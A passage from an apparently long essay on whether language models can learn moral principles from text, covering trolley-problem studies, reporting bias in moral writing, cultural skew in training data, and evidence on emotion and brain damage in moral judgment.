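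Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, ran a larger study with about 5,000 people. In the most closely matched pair of cases, Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track. On Ned's track a man's body stops the train, while on Oscar's a heavy object stops it and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Ned's act was judged permissible by 56% of the people who saw his case first, and Oscar's by 72% of those who saw his first.

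When people saw both cases together, only about 6% judged them differently. The researchers therefore went back to 207 people who had seen just one case, on average 20 weeks later, and showed them the other. A third now gave different verdicts, but only 23 of them, a tiny sample, gave explanations that the researchers could clearly score, and three of those were sufficient. People also mostly stop applying the principle once they see the two cases together, which counts slightly against the idea that they hold it deeply.

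### When reasons run out

In a 2000 study, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people said it was wrong and mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many stuck to their verdict while admitting they couldn't explain it. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

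In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argues that moral judgments usually come from fast, automatic intuitions, and that people mostly reason afterwards, to defend the judgment to others. He allows that other people's arguments can change our intuitions. Cushman, Young and Greene write in *Our multi system moral psychology* (2010) that studies of people who can't give a rational basis for their convictions are a central motivation for views of this kind.

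People write a great deal about why they think things are wrong, but if Haidt is right, much of it is a defence constructed after the fact. Someone who learned morality from these explanations alone would learn the wrong reasons, which is a worse problem than if people had written no explanations.

However, the story of Julie and Mark doesn't show that people follow a principle they can't state. Cushman and colleagues point out that the participants could state their principle, that brothers and sisters shouldn't have sex, but couldn't justify it. The people who readily said that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions might also have been dumbfounded if asked why, since everyone eventually reaches a principle they can't justify.

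Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman went further in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), arguing that participants did have reasons, which the experimenters had discounted. Many participants didn't believe that the affair would be harmless. Repeating that the story says it was harmless doesn't remove this reason, because they doubt the story. Their doubt is reasonable, since nobody deciding whether to sleep with a sibling could know in advance that it would end well.

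The same objection applies to the trolley cases. Hauser and colleagues collected 597 explanations of people's judgments about a woman who turns a train and a man who shoves someone in front of one. They set aside 267 as blank or as relying on added assumptions, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. But anyone who doubts that a body would stop a boxcar has a good reason to judge Evan more harshly than Dennis, since Evan would probably kill a man without saving anyone.

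Cushman and colleagues treat many such additions as inventions, partly because people offered them more often for some principles than for others, even where the stories were the same. Sincere doubts about the body could produce some of that pattern, since they would matter mainly in pairs like Evan and Dennis, where only one plan depends on it. But they can't explain all of it, because people added facts or said they had made a mistake about as often in the contact pairs, including pairs like Evan and Frank, where both plans depend on the body. So there is good evidence that people follow a principle they can't state, but it is probably weaker than the 32% figure suggests.

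### Unstated by the speaker, present in the writing

A moral principle that someone can't state may still appear in published text. The principle that most participants couldn't state is one of the most discussed in ethics. Philosophers call it the doctrine of double effect and usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas. Medical ethics courses use it to distinguish giving morphine for pain, knowing that it may hasten death, from giving it in order to kill. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people's judgments sometimes match prominent philosophical or legal principles that they aren't explicitly aware of.

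Text could contain evidence of the principle even if no philosopher had noticed it. Suppose thousands of people describe what someone did and how bad it was, and they all judge harm a little more harshly when it is used as a means, even if they don't know they do this. To predict their verdicts well, a learner would have to pick up this difference, much as it picks up grammatical rules that writers can't state.

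Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect how people represent events in nonmoral ways, and that this helps explain their effect on moral judgment. Ordinary sentences, not just trolley problems, often mark these distinctions. For example, "She cancelled the party to upset him" and "She cancelled the party, knowing it would upset him" describe different acts, and readers will react to them differently.

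### What language models pick up

Early tests of language models gave mixed results. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and labelled each for factors such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect. They then compared how often people and models approved of the act when each factor was present and when that factor was absent. No model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled people in their response to personal force, such as pushing.

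Yet an older OpenAI model, shown a few examples, labelled the moral factors correctly 71% of the time. This is nearly the reverse of the human result, since the model could name the distinctions moderately well but its verdicts didn't clearly follow the one about means. The test is imprecise, however, because it used only 62 stories, which also differ in many other ways.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) controlled the stories more tightly in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* by having GPT-4 fill in templates based on causal diagrams. In one story, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. This harm is either a means to the improvement or a side effect of it. The harm either depends on Noor or would happen anyway because of a city mandate, and Noor either does the work or fails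 to stop a colleague from doing it. Combining these options gives eight versions of each story.

A hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated 80 such items. Both people and models were less accepting of harm used as a means and of avoidable harm, but showed no clear difference between action and omission. The effects were weak even in people. The stories were new, so the models couldn't recall the answers, but some contain the phrase "As a means to", which reveals that the harm is a means. GPT-4 was rather like the human participants in that its ratings responded to the difference between means and side effects, even though it couldn't reliably keep the two apart when writing both versions in one go.

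More recent tests often reuse the classic cases. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 about pulling a lever to divert a trolley and about pushing a person off a footbridge, using four wordings of each case. Every model endorsed pushing less often than pulling in every wording. When the prompt described the cases in full, GPT-4o always endorsed pulling and never endorsed pushing, while the reasoning model o3 endorsed pulling 94% of the time and pushing 43% of the time.

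But GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing 92% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether it was "morally permissible", compared with at most 7% of the time in the other wordings. It is hard to credit a model with following a principle when its answer depends this much on the phrasing.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them to state the principle they had applied. All five permitted diverting the trolley, but they disagreed on some cases, including footbridge variants. GPT-5.5 explained that diverting the trolley doesn't use the lone worker as a means as directly as the actions in other versions of the dilemma use their victims. Most people in the 2006 study couldn't state this distinction. But the principle GPT-5.5 gave was to minimise the loss of life, which would also permit pushing someone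 off the footbridge.

Switching on the models' reasoning mode changed their verdicts less often than it changed the ethical theory they cited. Haidt might expect this when reasons come after the judgment. However, the cited theory also varied more than the verdict when Madur asked the same question again, so some of the change is noise.

Pushing someone differs from pulling a lever both in physical contact and in whether harm is used as a means, so these two comparisons can't show which principle people are following. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the difference between action and omission. In one of its 218 pairs of scenarios, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he will do it only if you tell him to, and in the second, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions leaves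 the deer to suffer in the first and lets it die in the second, so its recommendations can't be based on the outcome.

Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs, and larger models did it less often than smaller ones in the same family. Lee and colleagues also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found this bias to be stronger in models than in people. Because doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", a habit of answering "no" would produce the same result. Still, a model may exaggerate a human tendency rather than reproduce it.

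### Moral categories inside the models

Researchers can also look for moral distinctions in a model's internal activity. So far they have mostly looked for the categories of moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop. The theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. It groups them into those that protect individuals and those that bind people into communities.

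Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They compared each model's internal activity on short scenarios about different moral foundations, and used the average differences to define a direction for each foundation. These directions also distinguished Reddit posts by the foundations that human readers had assigned to them. The structure emerged in pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it. Adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its moral answers predictably, which suggests that the model uses this information.

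Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of three small language models. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one of six moral foundations from matched neutral sentences. The directions the probes learned had an average similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore represent the foundations as distinct but related.

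The theory's two groups of foundations didn't appear in the models. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects the statistics of the training text, which is plausible, but the evidence against the theory is weak. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test couldn't have reached the usual threshold for significance even if the models had matched the theory exactly.

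If the conclusion is right, models learn how moral concerns occur together in writing, which may differ from how people's minds relate them. Loyalty and fairness are also everyday words, so we learn little about principles people can't state by finding those two concepts inside a model. Probing models for the difference between Evan and Dennis would be more informative.

### The textbook problem

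Trolley cases are common in textbooks, blogs and research papers, and Madur considers it almost certain that all five models were trained on such material. GPT-5.5's remark about "other trolley variants" somewhat supports this. This exposure hardly matters for the claim that text lacks the principle, since textbooks are text. But it makes it very difficult to tell whether a model can recover a principle from people's verdicts alone. New stories like Noor's prevent a model from reproducing a memorized answer, but it may still apply a doctrine it memorized.

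A better test would use a principle that psychologists discover in people's judgments only after developers have collected a model's training text. Alternatively, researchers could remove the philosophy and psychology from the training text and keep the stories and quarrels. If the model still judged Evan and Dennis differently, it would have learned the principle from the writing of people who couldn't state it.

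## What do people leave out when they write about right and wrong?

A model can learn a principle from people's stories and quarrels only if the relevant events appear in them. When people write about their lives, they skip what their readers already know and report what seems unusual or important, which creates reporting bias.

### Murders and hugs

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports how often various phrases occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes are mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes.

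These counts are rough. Writers are more likely to have punctual people "arrive on time" than "be on time", and many of the murders are probably fictional. But no plausible correction would make murder more common than hugging.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest two reasons why people leave things out. The first is that, as the philosopher Paul Grice held, cooperative speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more, so someone who writes that they bought a book doesn't add that they then owned it. The second is that people write about what interests them or matters to them. A report on a forest fire will list the homes destroyed but probably not the chipmunks killed. Gordon and Van Durme also give examples of knowledge so basic that hardly anyone states it, including that people do things for reasons, such as avoiding suffering.

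Both causes tend to keep decent behaviour out of text. A kept promise is expected and makes a dull story, whereas a broken one surprises people and matters a lot to the person let down.

### A thousand kept promises

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose the people of a small town keep 1,000 promises and break 10. They write about 1% of the promises they keep and 50% of those they break, so the town's writing contains 10 kept promises and 5 broken ones. A reader who assumes that text mirrors life will conclude that the townspeople break a third of their promises (5 out of 15), when they actually break about 1% (10 out of 1,010).

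The ratio of broken to kept promises in the text equals the ratio in life multiplied by how many times more likely people are to write about a broken one. Here that gives 1/100 × 50, or 1/2. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help. Ten such towns would produce reports of 100 kept promises and 50 broken ones, and the naive reader would still conclude that a third of promises are broken. If he knew the two rates of writing, he could divide by them to recover the true numbers, but he can't learn those rates from the reports alone, so someone has to go and watch the town. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with image captions, where training on more captions doesn't by default teach models what caption writers leave out.

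People can be misled in this way too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals reflect the poor information about colour in sighted people's speech. But a learner can sometimes correct for part of this reporting bias. Earlier researchers had found that small language models exaggerated it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, such as GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and found that these models partly overcame the bias.

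### What a complaint gives away

One way to overcome reporting bias is to pay attention to what writers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", from which a reader can infer that dropped glasses often break. Moral writing is full of sentences like this. In "He promised to come, but he never showed up", the "but" makes sense only if people who promise to come usually do. "She didn't even say sorry" implies that she should have. Someone who read only complaints could work out many of the rules that people were breaking, and might even realise that people usually keep them.

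Reporting bias probably distorts a learner's idea of how people behave more than its idea of how they should behave. But judging well requires both to be accurate. If a friend hasn't repaid a loan on time, someone who thinks people break a third of their promises will suspect him of cheating, when he has most likely forgotten.

This method also depends on somebody complaining, and tact may leave very little trace in writing whether it succeeds or fails. If a patient politely refuses pain relief and the nurse realizes she needs it, she gets it and has nothing to complain about. If he takes her at her word, she stays in pain and says nothing, because she still doesn't want to be a nuisance.

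### Moral life off the page

Researchers need a source other than written text to find out how much of moral life goes unwritten. For *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann and colleagues (2014) signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They reported such an act in 28.9% of 13,240 responses, with moral acts in 15.3% and immoral acts in 13.6%.

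Participants were more likely to report doing or receiving a good act than a bad one, but they were more than twice as likely to hear about a bad act as a good one through gossip and other indirect channels. This comes close to a direct measure of reporting bias in morality. Vanity may explain some of the first result, since people are good at overlooking their own bad acts, but it doesn't explain why they also reported receiving more good acts than bad ones.

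*The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) measured how often morality comes up in speech. For the study, 542 Americans carried a device that recorded short snippets of sound at intervals through the day. Trained students read 50,961 transcribed snippets and found moral content, including plain uses of words like "right" and "wrong", in 4.7% of them. People in separate surveys estimated that about 21.5% of their conversations touched on morality.

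The gap between those two figures is less surprising given that a conversation lasts much longer than a snippet. Two friends who talk for half an hour and spend two minutes on whether a colleague behaved badly can fairly say that their conversation touched on morality, but most snippets of it would contain nothing moral. The participants were also far from typical, since they included breast cancer patients and people who had recently separated from their spouses. Still, 4.7% is low, especially since the count of moral snippets was broad enough to include remarks like "I love you too sweet pea".

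Atari and colleagues take seriously the possibility that morality matters less in everyday life than people suppose. They also mention that people in cultures with strict norms may not talk about good behaviour when they expect it. Films of people at home and in their villages suggest that this happens much more widely. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, found 1,100 occasions, in eight languages, when someone sought a small favour, such as passing a knife, with one every 2.3 minutes on average. People helped seven times as often as they refused. In most of the languages they usually helped without saying anything, but they put 73 of 75 refusals into words and normally gave a reason.

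A transcript of these scenes would therefore contain nearly all the refusals but miss much of the help, rather like the town's writing about promises. It would also be hard to interpret, because only 16 of 90 refusals included "no" or an equivalent. Most people gave only their reason and left the other person to infer the refusal.

Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, looked for thanks in recordings from the same project. They counted even a nod or the word "sweet", but found thanks after only 51 of 928 granted requests. English speakers expressed gratitude most often, after 14.5% of granted requests, and speakers of Cha'palaa in Ecuador never did in 96 cases. Yet English has hundreds of books and websites that teach children to say thank you. This writing exaggerates good behaviour because people write advice about what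 they would like to happen. A learner who took the advice as a description would overestimate how often people thank each other, even in English-speaking homes.

### Outrage online

People write about morality far more in some places than in others. Atari and colleagues also used a trained classifier to look for moral content in private Facebook posts. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues labelled tweets about five American controversies, such as Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. They counted a tweet as outrage if it expressed both a feeling like anger or disgust at a perceived wrong and a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Lee, Neumann and colleagues used data on Reddit comments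 that an automatic classifier had scored for toxicity.

| Study | Material | Looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | 111,886 private Facebook posts | Any moral content | 2.2% of posts |
| Brady and colleagues | 26,000 tweets about five controversies | Moral outrage | 20% to 53% of tweets, depending on the controversy |
| Lee, Neumann and colleagues | Active Reddit accounts over 18 months | At least one severely toxic comment | 3.1% of accounts |

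These shares measure different things, and Brady and colleagues deliberately chose episodes that had caused an uproar. But a learner that read mainly such tweets would get a very different idea of how people talk about right and wrong than one that read the Facebook posts.

Moralising also spreads. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes an earlier finding that each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20%. Readers' reactions may also influence what people write next. Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets and found that a doubling of likes and shares for outrage predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small but could add up over time, and two experiments with 240 people had results in the same direction. *Twitter (X) use predicts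 substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports that the same person's outrage was 0.19 standard deviations higher with Twitter use.

A few people also write far more than everyone else. The 3.1% of Reddit accounts that had posted a severely toxic comment produced a third of all the content on the site. When Lee, Neumann and colleagues asked Americans what share of accounts had posted such comments, the average guess was 41%. Participants were good at recognising severely toxic comments, and in the first survey they estimated the group's share of all content almost correctly, at 38%. Their mistake seems to have been about how few of these accounts there were.

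The size of this error depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. The 3.1% figure is based on comments that the classifier expected nine in ten people to find severely toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, the figure rises to 33% of accounts, which is much closer to people's guesses. People who learned the true figures saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens than people who didn't, although their general trust in human nature was no higher. An LLM could easily make the same mistake, since its training data may include millions of comments without showing how many people wrote them.

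### What a transcript loses

An ordinary transcript, even one that records every word, leaves out tone of voice, timing, gaze, silence and whatever the speakers remember about each other.

Tone is the easiest omission to test. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), the psychologist Justin Kruger and his colleagues had people send each other sarcastic and serious statements by voice or email. Listeners could tell which was which 73% of the time, but email readers could do so only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Senders expected about 78% either way. This suggests that people may not write down what a transcript loses, because they don't notice that anything is missing.

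Listeners also take silence as a clue to how willing someone is. Felicia Roberts, Alexander Francis and Melanie Morgan (2006) edited recordings of telephone calls so that the same agreement to a request came either straight away or after a pause of up to 1.2 seconds. The longer the pause, the less willing the speaker seemed. In writing, every version would be "Sure". Kobin Kendrick and Judith Holler (2017) found that people mostly looked at the questioner when giving a welcome answer and looked away when giving an unwelcome one. The nurse's patient gives him this sort of clue when she glances at the corridor before saying "Don't trouble yourself".

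Faces affect what people do as well as what they understand. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect*, which covers one field study and two laboratory experiments, concludes that people agree to requests made in person partly because they anticipate the look on the asker's face. The effect was weaker when the asker's face was inexpressive.

Unlike these experiments, *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro, 2013) measured moral judgments. Participants thought worse of a man who kept the money from a wallet he found if he decided immediately than if heThought about it for a long time. They thought better of a man who returned it if he decided immediately. The participants learned about the timing by reading, so a writer can convey it in a word if he notices it and thinks it worth mentioning. People who write test vignettes decide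 for their readers whether to include it. Shared history is harder to study, because experimenters can't easily give two strangers a past, and writing one down would often take many pages.

### Whose morality gets written down

There are about 7,000 living languages, but English alone makes up over 40% of Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. By contrast, Floyd and colleagues describe Cha'palaa, Murrinhpatha in Australia and Siwu in Ghana as unwritten minority languages. For some of the languages in their study, the largest collections available are the researchers' own recordings, which run from about ten to just over ninety hours.

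Moral teaching in an oral tradition may also depend on who is listening. In *Wisdom Sits in Places* (1996), the anthropologist Keith Basso describes a young Western Apache woman who wore pink plastic curlers to a girl's puberty ceremony, where custom called for women to wear their hair loose. About two weeks later, at a party, her grandmother told a short story about a foolish Apache policeman and named the place where it happened. The young woman left because she understood that the story was aimed at her. Two years later she told Basso that the place still stalked her. Basso's book now records the episode, but a transcript of the party alone would give a stranger no hint that anyone had been told off, because the story doesn't mention curlers or disrespectful granddaughters.

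*Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared GPT's answers on a values survey with those of over 94,000 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). The training text is an obvious explanation, but the people who rate models' answers in post-training may also have influenced the results.

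In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE psychological tests in English and Chinese. Both models' answers were more group-minded and took more account of context in Chinese. As with Persian politeness, the models had learned more than one culture's outlook, and the language of the question affected which one their answers reflected. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives reasons to doubt such tests. It reports that a model's apparent cultural leanings changed with the format of the questions, and that its leanings on some issues didn't predict its leanings on others.

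This is a good reason to distrust claims that a model has the values of a particular country. It is less reassuring for speakers of Cha'palaa, because no change of language or format can draw out an outlook that the model's training text hardly covers. Asking questions in Chinese works because the model was trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

### What novelists put back

Novelists deliberately record much of what people leave out of ordinary writing and talk. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that some truths about how to live can be properly stated only in a narrative. One of her examples is a scene in Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* in which Adam Verver and his daughter Maggie, who have always been too close, accept that they must part for the sake of her marriage. They hardly say so to each other. Nussbaum thinks that much of what Adam does well is coming to see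 Maggie as a grown woman with desires of her own. A summary such as "He gave her up for her own good" is accurate but leaves out most of what was good about what he did.

Nussbaum therefore agrees with McDowell that rules can't replace moral perception, but she thinks the right kind of writing can express it. Grice's principle helps to explain why novels can do this. A novel's readers have never met the characters, so the author has to supply the history, the glances and the silences that friends would take for granted. Diaries and letters are closer to real events but often less complete, since a diarist doesn't need to explain her own husband to herself. Fiction has its own reporting bias. It tends to leave out routine good conduct, such as keeping ordinary promises, because few people would read a novel about it.

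Psychologists have tested whether reading fiction makes people better at understanding others. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* in 2013 that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction did better on tests such as judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) combined data from three research groups, with 792 participants, and found no such benefit. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Kidd and Castano's was one of the eight that failed to replicate.

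Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give slightly more encouraging results. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved people's understanding of others by about 0.15 standard deviations. Lena Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect, 0.14, across 70 experiments on a wider range of mental abilities. If the 0.15 effect is real, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54% of the time.

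These experiments are a weak test of Nussbaum's view, which is about careful reading over many years. People who have read a lot of fiction tend to score a little better, but perhaps perceptive people enjoy novels more. Recognising an emotion from a pair of eyes is also only a small part of moral competence, and a good con man could do it. We can learn even less about LLMs from these experiments, because the participants had already spent decades among other people and had little left to learn from a short story, whereas an LLM first learns about people from text.

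## Does moral judgment depend on feelings and a body?

A reader who has felt ashamed can use the memory to understand a novelist's description of shame. An LLM has no such memory, though it was trained on far more writing about shame than any person could read. If moral competence depends on having feelings, an LLM might lack something it needs even if text described those feelings perfectly.

Feelings could matter in several ways. A child who is upset when another child cries may learn from this that hitting is wrong. An adult's discomfort may help her decide a hard case. And someone who has decided what is right may not do it unless she cares. Much of the evidence on whether feelings are necessary for any of this comes from people who lack some of them.

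### Patients who still know the rules

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps produce social emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people who had damage to this area on both sides of the brain, caused by a burst aneurysm or tumour surgery in adulthood. Their intelligence was mostly normal, and earlier research suggested that people with such damage still know moral and social norms. But the patients showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in daily life, and disturbing pictures didn't produce the usual skin response.

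The patients read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The patients mostly answered like the other two groups. For example, they all refused to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed on 13 scenarios that pitted a repugnant act against the welfare of more people, such as smothering a baby to save a group. In each of these, a larger share of the patients endorsed the act than of either comparison group, and overall their odds of doing so were about five times as high.

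Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the usual emotional reaction and relied on explicit norms instead. The norm against harming people and the norm of helping as many as possible both forbid abandoning a baby for convenience, but they conflict over smothering a baby to save others. If this is right, someone who had only the written norms might do well on easy cases but diverge from other people on hard ones.

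But the theory doesn't easily explain results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers unusually often, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotional responsiveness can't explain both results in any simple way. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage dulls people's concern for others but also makes them quick to anger when frustrated. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory then predicts both more and less emotion.

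The patients may also have problems beyond emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review, describes evidence that they judge mostly by outcomes and neglect intentions, so they may be lenient towards someone who tried and failed to harm a colleague. The review suggests that they struggle to take account of anything they can't currently perceive.

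*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and the ability to imagine scenes. These patients approved of sacrificing one person for many less often than healthy people, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. So stronger emotion goes with less acceptance of such sacrifices, as Koenigs and colleagues would expect.

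It is less clear that the patients with prefrontal damage judged badly. A utilitarian philosopher would say that they, unlike everyone else, got the hard cases right. The study is decent evidence that feelings influence people's verdicts when norms conflict, but it doesn't show that good verdicts require feelings.

### Damage in infancy

People who suffer this damage as adults have already had decades of normal feeling to learn from. In 1999, researchers at the University of Iowa described two people who had suffered it as infants. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other when he was three months old. By the time of the study they were 20 and 23. Both had grown up in stable homes with attentive parents, and their siblings behaved normally. But they stole, lied frequently, threatened people and neglected their own children,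 and neither showed any guilt.

Patients whose brains were damaged early in life had normal general intelligence, but unlike patients injured as adults, they did badly even when they only had to talk about moral problems. They reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, although their parents and teachers had presumably told them the rules many times. The researchers suggested that the damage had disrupted the brain's system of reward and punishment, through which children normally acquire social knowledge.

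A later study from the same university, the University of Iowa, compared people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged early in life with people whose damage occurred in adulthood. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* reports that those with early damage made more self-serving judgments. One of them thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. People with adult damage rejected self-serving acts about as firmly as healthy people did.

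These cases are good evidence that feelings help people learn morality, but very few such cases exist. The two people in the 1999 study also did badly on a planning puzzle and a gambling game, so they may have had more general difficulty learning from experience.

It is also risky to generalise from these two people to machines. Children learn from being told off largely because it is unpleasant, so a child who doesn't mind it will learn little. Pretraining corrects an LLM whether or not it minds being wrong. An LLM can state and apply the rules that these two people never absorbed, so whatever role feelings play in teaching a child those rules, something else can evidently fill that role for a machine.

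### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt and empathy. Psychopaths hear and read the same moral language as everyone else, so studying them might show how much of morality someone can learn without caring about it.

Psychologists have tested whether moral judgment depends on feelings by asking whether psychopaths can distinguish moral rules from conventions. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes the usual test, in which children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even then. In 1995, James Blair reported that a small group of imprisoned psychopaths failed to make this distinction. They tended to say that every transgression was wrong whatever the authorities said, so their answers were stricter than other people's. Blair attributed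 this to their lack of empathy, since someone who doesn't see a victim's suffering as a reason not to hit him will see little difference between the rule against hitting and the rule against talking.

However, a prisoner who wants to seem reformed also has a motive to call every act wrong. To make this strategy less useful, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a version of the test that forced them to choose between the two categories. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they performed. Their IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did, so the result doesn't completely rule out a link between psychopathy and poor moral judgment. But Aharoni and colleagues reasonably conclude that there isn't enough data to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

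Psychopaths may still have narrower gaps in their knowledge. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that people in the general population with high psychopathy scores differ from others mainly in how they judge frightening someone, and much less in how they judge physical harm. Most standard dilemmas involve physical harm, which could explain why so many studies find no difference. The paper argues that reasoning from the meanings of words can't produce a moral response without the appropriate feelings.

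*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. Psychopathy seemed to affect both the workers' own standards and their grasp of society's. A person can accurately report that others disapprove of an act while seeing nothing wrong with it.

*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits affected what people said they would choose to do but not what they judged to be right. Together, these studies suggest that a lack of feeling damages people's motivation more than their knowledge of right and wrong. They are weaker evidence about judgment in subtle cases, since most of the tests used simple and obvious wrongs.

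### Does disgust make people harsher?

Researchers can also study feelings by producing them in healthy people. In 2005, Haidt and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, such as "often". The participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained that word. Some even condemned Dan, a student who picks discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. They couldn't point to anything he had done wrong, but felt he was up to something.

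This fits Haidt's view that intuitions usually come first and reasons afterwards. Other researchers reported similar effects from bad smells, dirty desks and bitter drinks. If they were right, a smell unrelated to the case could partly cause a moral judgment.

Most of the reported effect of disgust on moral judgment seems to have been an illusion. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies and found that disgust unrelated to the behaviour being judged made judgments harsher by only about 0.11 standard deviations. The effect vanished when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which 57 people had drunk something bitter, sweet or neutral before judging others' behaviour. With 1,137 participants in several laboratories, they found no sign that the bitter drink made people harsher.

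These failures undermine the claim that any passing disgust can sway moral judgment, but they provide little evidence about whether feelings that respond to the case itself are useful. A bad smell carries no information about whether Dan did wrong, whereas the nurse's discomfort when his patient winces is a response to her pain.

### Colour without sight

A different worry is that people need experience to understand moral words. Someone who has never been in pain might learn to use "cruel" correctly without fully grasping why cruelty is so bad. Psychologists and philosophers use the term "grounding" for the link between a word and the perceptions, feelings and social experience that help give it meaning.

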